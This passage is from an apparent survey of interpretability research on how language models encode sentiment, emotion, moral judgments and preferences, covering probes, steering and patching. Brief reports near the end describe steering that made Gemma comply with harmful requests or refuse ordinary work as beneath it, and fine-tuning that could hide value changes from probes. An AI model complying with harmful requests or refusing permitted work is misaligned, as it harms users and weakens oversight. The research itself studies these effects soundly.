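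In layer 8, the correlations with human ratings for the nearly empty, random and misaligned sentences were within 0.01 of each other, so the vector there mostly reflected the word itself. By layer 11, the correlation was 0.76 for the nearly empty sentence and 0.55 for the misaligned one.

"It is unpleasant to think of" is close to an emotional report, though it doesn't say who has the feeling. So in GPT-2's upper layers, a reported feeling changes the vector at the word for its object. GPT-2 may represent the object as less pleasant in that sentence. Or, because the object is the last word, its vector may simply contain a summary of the sentence so far, which the model needs to predict what comes next, without linking the unpleasantness to the object in particular. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the change doesn't carry over to the next text, because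 reading a sentence doesn't alter the model's parameters.

Correlations in GPT-2's top layer were low at first, at 0.32 for the nearly empty sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan traced this to eight of the vector's 768 numbers, which made up over 80% of its length and obscured the rest. After they removed the eight main directions of variation, the correlation rose to 0.76. Removing two directions brought layer 8 to 0.87, and a larger model, GPT-Neo, reached 0.89. Aligned templates gave higher scores, 0.90 and 0.93, but they already contain the human rating in words, so the lower figures are fairer.

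The correlation was much weaker for rare words. GPT-2 has a single token for a common word but splits an uncommon one into pieces. On the list of 13,915 words, the correlation was 0.70 for whole words in the first layer, but reached only 0.46 for split words, and not until layer 8. GPT-2 apparently has to work out the tone of a rare word from its parts and has fewer examples to learn it from.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison on a far larger scale, projecting a language model's vectors for 44,728 English words onto a valence axis. The projections had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. For *arousal*, meaning how exciting or calming a word is, the correlation was only 0.23. The paper suggests that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word doesn't convey. This difference is convenient for studying value judgments, because single words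 preserve how good or bad something sounds better than they preserve other parts of emotion.

### From pleasant to right

A value judgment usually involves more than pleasantness. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction in embedding space that separates right actions from wrong ones. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model trained on English books and Wikipedia, with an add-on that produces one embedding for a whole sentence.

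They first chose verbs that earlier work had found to be positive, neutral or negative, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal". They put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the embeddings of the questions. A *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, then gave them a top direction m that accounted for 25.64% of the variance. The moral score of any new phrase with embedding u is

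score = u · m,

which they rescaled so that "kill people" scored −1.

To check the scores, they asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-or-no questions about the same actions. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79. Some of the individual scores are shown below, with the human answers on the same scale from −1 to 1.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
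|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The phrase "killing time" shows that the score doesn't depend only on the worst word. The direction also ranked the more acceptable of two similar statements higher in 84% of 966 pairs. For example, it ranked shooting at a paper target above shooting at a person.

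BERT's most interesting mistake is its low score for "eating meat". Most people eat meat and think it is fine, but they rarely say so in writing, and many people who write about whether to eat meat object to it. If that explains the low score, the direction reflects which actions people condemn in writing, which can differ from what most people believe.

The choice of verbs also strongly affects the result. When Schramowski's team started from randomly chosen verbs, the top direction accounted for less of the variance (14.73% on average) and had at best a moderate correlation with people's answers. So the moral direction stands out when researchers begin with actions that already differ strongly in how right or wrong they are, but it is not the main way BERT's sentence embeddings vary in general. Those actions also differ in pleasantness. Loving and helping are nicer to think about than stealing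 and lying, so part of the moral direction could be ordinary valence.

Hämmerl and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to multilingual models in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese, in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They found that the models encoded different moral biases, but that these did not necessarily match how people's opinions differ between cultures. The match should have been better if models simply absorbed the judgments of each language's speakers. Such models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others, which may explain some of the mismatch.

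*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used the embeddings of words with known moral meanings to estimate the probability that each of nearly 14,000 English nouns is morally positive. The estimates correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. The researchers had assumed they would, because morally repulsive ideas should evoke unpleasant feelings, and took the correlation as a sign that their method worked. But this correlation can't also show that moral tone is separate from pleasantness, even though something can be unpleasant without being immoral, such as a dentist's drill. Testing whether a model uses the same internal parts for "I can't stand it" and "it is wrong" requires interventions, which a later section covers.

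Association tests can also use words for worth instead of pleasure. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) applied embeddings to billions of words from conversation, film, books and the internet. It found that words for humans were more closely associated with concern and value, as opposed to indifference and worthlessness, than words for other animals were. Few of those texts can have been written to argue that humans matter more than other animals, but people's habit of writing with concern about some creatures and not others would be enough to produce the bias.

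### How a new word gets its tone

The studies so far concern long-established words. To observe how a word acquires its tone, psychologists use invented words. In *Learning new words via reading*, Dong, Mak and colleagues (2025) had 76 adults read short diary entries by an alien who was learning English and sometimes used words from its own language. The alien began one entry with "I had a plarous argument with my friend today" and went on to say that the friend's plarous words hurt its feelings. Each participant read 30 invented adjectives. Each adjective appeared in two entries, which were both positive, both negative or both neutral.

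When the participants then suggested an English word with the same meaning, their suggestions matched the tone of the entries. On a pleasantness scale from 1 to 9, the suggestions averaged 4.89 for words from negative entries, 5.62 for neutral ones and 5.98 for positive ones. In the "plarous" example, two short texts were enough for the reader to go from a report of hurt feelings to an evaluation of the words that caused them.

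Explicit judgments gave less clear results. A day later, participants classified each word as positive, negative or neutral and were right 42% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They were right on only 37% of the negative words, partly because they were reluctant to call any word negative. They may have picked up a tone without being able to name it, or they may have forgotten it overnight.

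Dong and colleagues review earlier experiments that found similar effects for nouns. In a 2020 experiment, nine invented nouns all took on the tone of the five passages in which readers met them. A 2024 experiment found the effect for concrete nouns, such as those for tools, but not for abstract nouns, such as those for religion.

The spelling of an invented word also helps predict how pleasant people find it. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, used 1,500 invented words that people had rated for pleasantness without any context. They fitted a regression to predict the valence of real words from a model's static embeddings, then applied it to the invented words, representing each word by the average of its token vectors. The predictions correlated with the human ratings in all five language models tested, from 0.33 for GPT-2 to 0.41 for Llama 3.2. A simpler regression that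 used only how often each letter occurs also reached 0.41. On invented words that don't closely resemble any one real word, the letter regression reached 0.55, compared with 0.39 for Llama.

The models' vectors therefore partly match people's sense of which invented words sound nasty, even though nobody has used those words to report a feeling. Waal and Cassani then put 51 of the words into 100 sentence frames that ranged from very negative to very positive. In GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and a multilingual version of BERT, the sentence almost entirely determined the valence of the word's vector. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the word kept much of its original valence and shifted most when the sentence clashed with it.

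The made-up words also affected the embeddings of the sentences they appeared in. A nasty-sounding word made the embedding of a cheerful sentence, such as one calling a "puyfred" cute, slightly less positive. In GPT-2 and multilingual BERT, the pattern resembled the one for real words.

Unlike Dong's readers, the models in this study learned nothing about the new words, because no one trained them on those words. The results show the tone a word starts with before a model has been trained on it. They also mean that an unpleasant vector for a rare word, such as an unfamiliar surname or brand name, doesn't prove that anyone has written unpleasant things about the person or brand.

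### Tracing a tone to its documents

For embeddings, researchers can work out which texts a bias came from. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) did this for GloVe in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Their method relies on the fact that GloVe sees a document only through the counts it adds to the table. Removing document k from the training text means subtracting its counts:

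X′ = X − X⁽ᵏ⁾.

Retraining GloVe without each document in turn would take far too long, so the team used *influence functions*, a statistical technique that estimates how a fitted model would change if some of its data were slightly different. They estimated the new word vectors from the co-occurrence counts without the document, then used those vectors to estimate the new WEAT effect size. The difference between the old and new effect sizes is the document's contribution to the bias.

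*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* estimated how much each document in a training corpus contributes to bias in GloVe embeddings. It used Simple English Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, and measured bias with two of the original word embedding association tests. One measures how strongly science and the arts are associated with gender, and the other measures how strongly musical instruments and weapons are associated with pleasantness. To check the estimates, the study removed sets of documents and retrained GloVe. The measured changes in bias closely matched the predictions, and removing the documents with the largest estimated contributions changed the bias far more than removing random ones.

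This is some of the most direct evidence that particular texts produce particular evaluative associations, and it is causal, because the researchers changed the text and measured the result. But the documents that most affect an association needn't express the bias themselves. An article complaining that few women become astronomers puts "women" near "astronomy", so it weakens the association between science and men. Similarly, a sympathetic essay about someone's fear of dogs could lower the score of "dog" more than a short rant against dogs. An editor who chose documents by the opinions they express would probably pick different ones than the influence method does.

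The method can't be applied directly to language models, because they learn from the order of words and have no table of counts to subtract from.

### Word lists, rare names and behaviour

Critics of association tests have objected first to the word lists. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The effect size, d, can mislead in the extreme case where each target set has one word. The standard deviation is then always half the difference between the two scores, so d is 2 or −2 even if the scores are almost identical. Toney-Wails and Caliskan reply that all their lists have at least eight words and that this minimum reduces the problem.

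Another way to answer the objection is to repeat the test with different word lists. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words with much larger sets from LIWC, a standard dictionary for analysing text. European American names still came out as more pleasant than African American ones, as Caliskan-Islam's team had found, so at least one important result doesn't depend on a few chosen words. Men's and women's names showed no clear difference in pleasantness.

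The result of an embedding association test may depend on how common the names are. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, trained embeddings on social media posts from different American metropolitan areas. Areas where the embeddings linked Black names with unpleasant words also scored higher on several measures of racial hostility, but the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often the names occurred. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, and Black names are rare in posts from places where few Black people live. The test would therefore have found a bias in those places even if nobody there had written anything hostile.

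The effect of word frequency is a serious problem for comparisons between groups of names, and it would also affect a comparison between a common dog breed and a rare one. It is less serious for valence in general. Pleasant words are only somewhat more common than unpleasant ones, so frequency alone couldn't produce correlations of 0.8 and above with people's ratings.

Associations may not affect what people do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 CVs that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview, and in the embeddings those names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. This shared pattern in text and hiring doesn't show that one caused the other. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also cite a 2016 laboratory study in which people's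 Implicit Association Test scores didn't predict how well they cooperated with others.

Bhatia and Walasek (2023) found that embeddings predict people's implicit attitudes much better when researchers combine the vectors with people's ratings of many words than when they measure distances to two short word lists. The weak link between embeddings and people's attitudes may therefore be partly due to how WEAT uses the embeddings. But implicit attitudes are measured only by reaction times, so the result doesn't show that embeddings predict how people behave.

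Language models have a similar gap between the associations in their embeddings and the judgments they make. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the valence of each word would give a film a lower score if its actors' names had unpleasant associations. Such a program has no way to correct for the names. A modern assistant has many layers of processing after the embedding and also goes through post-training, either of which could cancel an association or strengthen it. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, asking models to pair words predicted their later decisions better than measuring distances between embeddings did.

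## Reading sentiment, emotion and preference from hidden states

A hidden state, unlike a static embedding, could reflect whether a particular writer liked a particular dog. Researchers use probes to look for such information, and some now look for the model's own preferences the same way.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design of language model, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one character at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. It was trained only to predict the next character and was not told which reviews were favourable.

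The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the 4,096 units, and noticed that it relied mostly on one unit. A cut-off on that unit's value alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. The unit's value also rose and fell within a review as the writer moved between praise and complaint.

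When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the model wrote, the reviews mostly came out correspondingly positive or negative. One of the positive reviews includes the words "Highly recommended and also very happy!", which give a verdict and then a feeling. Verdicts and feelings usually agree in reviews, so the unit's value can represent both.

The model did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews, it reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only common words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model had learned little from product reviews about hospitality or atmosphere, which matter in restaurant reviews.

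### How to train a probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a score,

score = w · h + b,

where the vector w and the number b are all that it learns. To decide whether a text is positive, a common choice is to convert the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts w and b to fit texts that people have labelled, and leaves the language model unchanged. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states.

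Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, followed the usual procedure with ten emotions. They took 400 short descriptions of situations for each emotion, such as "Passing of my mother" for "devastated", and ran them through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They averaged the hidden states over each description and trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the descriptions. They chose the best layer using only those descriptions, then tested its probe once on the remaining 800. The probe identified the right emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

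### What a good score can hide

Guessing is too weak a baseline, because many of the descriptions contain words such as "scared". Bollepally's team therefore also trained a classifier using only which words a description contained, and it got 54.6% right. Using the hidden states raised accuracy by nine percentage points.

Removing emotion words is another way to test whether probes depend on them. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. In six models from the Llama and Gemma families, probes perfectly distinguished these scenes from 96 neutral ones. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene suggested was 1 to 7% less reliable than with texts that contained emotion words, and the drop was smallest in the larger models. So these probes detect more than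 keywords. They also correctly classified elaborate neutral scenes, but one person wrote all the scenes, and the probes may partly have detected that something important was happening.

A probe can also do well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name each word's part of speech. They then trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned labels that the researchers made up, so a probe can succeed on this task only by learning the answers word by word. They defined

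selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model.

An untrained model is another baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found probes can reach high accuracy even on encoders with random weights. It also notes that a hidden state can't contain more information about a property than the text it came from. A sentiment probe can show, at most, that the model has made information already in the text easy to read.

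Even a very accurate probe may measure something besides its target. Klein (2026) argues this with a simple example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N, where T is 1 for a negative review and 0 for a positive one, and N is 1 if the reviewer uses the first person and 0 otherwise. The second probe gives negative reviews 1 or 1.5 and positive reviews 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every negative review above every positive one. But putting a review into the first person raises the second probe's score by 0.5, half as much as changing the review from positive to negative.

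Klein tested this on Amazon reviews. The first person appears in 66% of the negative reviews and 68% of the positive ones, so it is normally almost unrelated to sentiment. Klein selected training reviews so that 90% of the negative ones used it and 90% of the positive ones didn't. A language model then added or removed the first person in other reviews without changing the opinion, such as by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Among equally accurate probes, these edits shifted the sentiment score by 6 to 25% of the gap between the scores of negative and positive reviews. When the first person was equally common in both groups of training reviews, the shift mostly disappeared.

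Differences in grammatical subject can distort comparisons between emotional reports and verdicts. If most negative examples are like "I hated the soup" and most positive ones are like "The soup is excellent", the probe will partly measure whether the subject is the speaker or the soup.

Even when a probe measures the right property, later layers of the model may not use that property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into simpler features of the model's hidden states. The features that best matched the probe's direction weren't necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour, and the researchers had to intervene on the features to find out which ones did.

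### A shared space for emotions

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for several emotional directions at once and tested whether they transfer between kinds of text. They started with artificial data, neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion was the main thing that varied. They averaged the hidden states over each text, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions, as Schramowski's team did for moral questions.

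In Llama 3.1 8B, the first direction resembled valence, with happiness, surprise and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. The next few roughly resembled control, approach versus avoidance, and arousal, though most mixed several properties. The order of emotions along the first direction was similar from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

The researchers then used eight datasets of text written by people, including Reddit comments, tweets, headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The paper reports five languages but lists six: English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. For each emotion, the researchers compared the average hidden state in the artificial sentences with the average in the human texts. The mean cosine similarity between the two averages was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending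 on the model and on whether the text was in English.

Linear probes correctly identified the emotion of a single text only 39 to 47% of the time, which is above chance. The emotional directions are still stable, because averaging over many angry texts cancels out their other content, whereas the hidden states for a single angry tweet also reflect its topic, such as a train or a football match.

The researchers measured how much the distances between texts stretched from the artificial data to the new data, where 1 means no change on average, and used maths word problems as a contrast. For Llama's instruction-tuned version, the figure was 0.78 for emotional texts in English and 1.01 for those in other languages, but about 29 for the maths problems. The Hindi stories and German plays fitted less well than the other emotional texts, probably because the models had seen less text like them.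 Keeman objects that the data behind this study also name emotions explicitly, so shared vocabulary could explain some of the agreement.

The emotion subspace also reflects only how the writers or their characters feel, which a model could learn through speaker modelling alone.

### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a model's internal estimate of how well its work is going. They used a guessing game in which the player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. The player eventually works out the criterion and from then on always meets it at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games using 50 criteria, and the researchers ran them through Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

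They took the first paragraph after the player had worked out the criterion, for instance "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, the player hasn't yet earned the point, and after it they have. The axis v is the difference between the hidden states in those two parts:

v = average over games of (mean h after − mean h before).

A new text's value is the average cosine similarity between v and the hidden states at its tokens. Only one of the 50 criteria asks for an emotion word, so the axis shouldn't depend on cheerful endings like the one in the sandwich example. On 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens after the criterion from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

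The axis also carried over to other tasks. On maths problems, its value fell just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. When the researchers steered the model towards higher values on the axis, it changed its approach less often.

They then tested whether training could raise the value of an arbitrary word. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give a chosen answer than a rejected one, to train each of 50 copies of Qwen to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. The axis was most active on that word in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% after. The value of the preferred words also rose in ordinary sentences, about 25 times as much as that of other words.

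This effect is fairly small compared with the change in behaviour. The models picked the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%, yet in most trials the axis was still more active on some other word.

The effect also depended on whether the assistant or the user used the word. In ten of the models, the share rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the assistant's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list of options. Steering the word's value in the user's list didn't make the model choose that word more often either. If the axis measured how much the model likes accordions, it should respond to an accordion in the user's list. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it measures the assistant's confidence in its own course of action.

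A second axis from the same games looks more like an evaluation of the word. The researchers found this "boundary" axis by comparing the paragraph after the first positive feedback with the one before it. Training raised the axis's activity on the preferred word in both positions. When the researchers steered the word in the user's list along the axis, the untrained model chose it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They suggest that the axis represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to win the user's approval.

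The value axis reflects more than the tone of a text. Among real user requests, some of the lowest values were for questions about whether Taiwan is part of China, but also for a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The highest were for dull, precise requests to extract figures from a document. Neither pattern appeared in the base model.

### A vector for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which task to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary requests, maths problems and harmful requests.

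They then gave each task i a utility μᵢ, which measures how much the model favours it. The statistical model behind this assumes that a task's appeal varies around μᵢ with variance σᵢ². The probability of choosing task i over task j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance. If one is ahead by exactly the combined spread in the denominator, its chance is 84%. The fitting procedure looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

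The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. They call its direction w the *preference vector*. An *evaluative representation*, in their terms, represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. They count the preference vector as one only if it predicts preferences across tasks and contexts, its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of the task changes, and steering along it changes what the model chooses.

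| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Changing one sentence about interests in a biography: matching task ranked first of 50 | 36 of 40 comparisons | 26 of 28 comparisons |
| Playing an evil character: harmful replies scored above harmless ones | Yes | No, but the gap narrows |
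| Effect of steering on the probability of choosing a task | 0.94 | 0.06 |

To test how much of a task's score its content explains, the researchers trained another probe on text embeddings from a separate encoder model. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the preference vector did, especially on new topics.

In the second test, the one closest to emotional reports, the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how the scores of cheese-related tasks changed. These changes had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In this setting, a sentence about a feeling alters how the model represents the object of the feeling, at least for the rest of the conversation. But the instructions attributed the feeling to the model itself, and the researchers didn't test sentences about other people's feelings, such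 as "my neighbour hates cheese", which would be more like most emotional reports in training data.

In the steering test, the researchers added the vector to the words of one task in the prompt and subtracted it from the words of the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. A random direction had no effect.

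Steering barely worked in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and single directions may have less effect in models like Qwen, which send each token through only some of their parts. Still, the result is a clear example of a property that a probe can detect but that researchers can't control by steering along the same direction.

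Even in Gemma, the vector isn't the only place where preferences are stored. Removing it from the hidden states left 98 to 99% of the model's choices unchanged, although adding it can change a choice.

### When the model plays someone else

Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds helpful tasks disgusting. They had the model read replies that fulfilled harmful requests and replies that fulfilled harmless requests on the same topics. By default, the vector scored the harmful replies 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones, but for Kross it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe still scored the harmful replies 1.01 points lower for Kross, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal.

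By default, the vector also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, and in Gemma this reversed when the model played a compulsive liar. The text encoder's scores also reversed when the prompt was an instruction to lie, so a reversal alone doesn't prove that the probe has found the model's own evaluation. Because the vector's scores differ between true and false statements, they seem to reflect a broad sense of "good".

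The vector tracks more than the Assistant's own preferences. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's ranking would get Kross's preferences slightly backwards. The probe trained on the Assistant instead predicted Kross's utilities weakly but in the right direction, with a correlation of +0.243. Across six characters, steering along the same vector moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%.

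Another possible explanation, that the vector measures how willing the model is to follow its instructions, doesn't fit all the results well. Positive steering did make Gemma comply with 65% of harmful requests, up from none. But it could also make Kross choose helpful tasks against his instructions, and at high strength it made the Assistant turn down work as beneath it.

Characters may share a representation of preferences only when a prompt sets up their roles. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the probe for the default Assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the Assistant's. A probe trained before fine-tuning could therefore miss a change in a model's values if the fine-tuning also changes where those values are stored.

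### Tone, speaker or model?

Most sentiment probes learn from labels for whole texts, so they may measure overall tone even when researchers want the writer's attitude to one thing. Klein trained probes to read what restaurant reviewers thought of the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service usually agreed. Changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83% of the gap between the scores for bad and good service in a Qwen model, and by 25 to 63% in a Gemma model. The effect was smaller but didn't always disappear when the two opinions were unrelated in the training reviews. Similarly, a probe for attitudes to dogs could give a low score to a happy dog in a miserable story.

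Models seem to represent whose feeling it is. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Anthropic's emotion study found separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. The choice of examples can affect which of these a probe finds. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used only third-person descriptions of emotions, because earlier work had shown that having a model write in the first person or play a role can shift the directions researchers extract.

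The preference vector is the best evidence here that the model has evaluations of its own, because it predicts the model's choices even when the prompt doesn't describe anyone's tastes. But it also tracks the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, which fits the idea that adopting an evaluation is a special case of modelling a speaker.

These probes also don't show where the default preferences came from. Jiang's team created a preference through training and saw its effect on hidden states, but they did so by rewarding a choice, and the training included no information about how anyone felt about accordions.

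## Changing sentiment and emotion inside a model

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, as the weak steering results for Qwen suggest. Researchers test this by changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the output.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose a model reads "This movie was great" or "This movie was terrible" and must label the review positive or negative. It gives each label a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. If "positive" has a logit of 5 and "negative" has a logit of 3, the *logit difference* is 2, which makes "positive" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "negative".

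*Activation patching* uses both sentences:

1. The researchers run the model on "This movie was great" and save its hidden states.
2. They run it on "This movie was terrible", but at one layer and one word they replace the hidden state with the saved one.
3. They let the model finish and measure how far the logit difference has moved towards its value for "great".
4. They repeat this at other layers and words.

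The sentences differ in only one word, so a patch that changes the answer must carry information about that word. That information could include more than sentiment, since "great" can also mean large. *Directional patching* is more specific because it replaces only the hidden state's position along one direction. For a hidden state h and a direction v of length 1, that position is h · v.

*Ablation* removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v, and steering adds a multiple of v:

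ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

steering: h′ = h + εv

Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which "great" is at 3 on the direction and "terrible" is at −2.

| Intervention on "terrible" | New position | What a changed answer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Directional patching from "great" | 3 | The direction carries a difference between the sentences that affects the answer |
| Ablation | 0 | The model relies on the direction for this answer |
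| Steering with ε = 10 | 8 | The direction can influence the answer |

If ablation has no effect, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Removing the preference vector from Gemma left nearly all its choices unchanged, although adding it could reverse them. Zero can also be an unusual position, so researchers sometimes use the average position over many texts instead. Steering can go too far. A position of 8 is well beyond that of either sentence, so the answer may depend on a state that no ordinary text would produce. Patching largely avoids this problem because the values it inserts come from real sentences.

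### A direction for sentiment

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of this kind, and it used small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. A typical prompt was "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". The prompt contains a verdict and a report of feeling, and the model has to complete it with another verdict.

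They used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in the hidden states at the adjectives. One subtracted the average hidden state for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another sorted the hidden states into two clusters without using the adjectives' positive or negative labels. The others were a linear probe, a principal component analysis and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which searches for the direction that changes the answer most when patched. In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

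The team then patched along these directions in Pythia-1.4B. They tested this on new prompts of the same form and on real sentences from film reviews, and reported the best layer for each direction.

| Direction | Answers reversed, invented reviews | Answers reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

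A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives can reverse how the model classifies real reviews. But DAS was the only method that did this more than about one time in six, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit because it searches for directions that change the model's answer. Patching worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that the direction captures more than the tone of single words.

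The researchers found the direction without using verbs, yet it worked on prompts that also contained verbs such as "hated". Verdicts and reported feelings seem to share this direction, as they shared the sentiment neuron.

The direction also reflects negation, which counts of neighbouring words ignore. In "You never fail", the hidden state at "fail" is on the negative side in GPT-2's first layer and on the positive side by the tenth. With the direction from clustering, this kind of reversal happened in 96% of 27 examples. When the researchers started from "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it" and steered GPT-2 further in the negative direction, its continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

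### Sentiment at the commas

Tigges's team also traced how sentiment travels through the model. *Attention heads* are the parts of a model that copy information from earlier words to later ones. In GPT-2, some heads copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie" in the prompt, a word with no sentiment of its own. Other heads used the sentiment stored at that "movie" and at the original words to produce the answer.

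The effect was clearer in short stories about two people, which the team gave to Pythia-2.8B. John hates parties, Mark loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers patched in values from a story with the opposite attitudes:

- Patching the whole phrase about each person's attitude, including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75%.
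- Patching the words without the comma reduced it by 38%.
- Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%.

The commas mattered about as much as the words "hates parties". In a version with full stops, the researchers added irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat, after each attitude. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

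Commas also matter in real reviews. The team took reviews with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8B had labelled correctly. Ablating the sentiment direction at every word cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full loss. The commas accounted for a smaller share of the drop in logit difference, which was 18% with only the commas ablated and 71% with every word ablated. Ablating random directions changed each measure by less than 1%.

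In the party stories, the sentiment encoded at a comma is one person's attitude. The model tracks John's hatred of parties separately from Mark's love of them and uses John's attitude to predict how he will feel. This is speaker modelling, which doesn't require the model to evaluate parties itself.

### How much one direction explains

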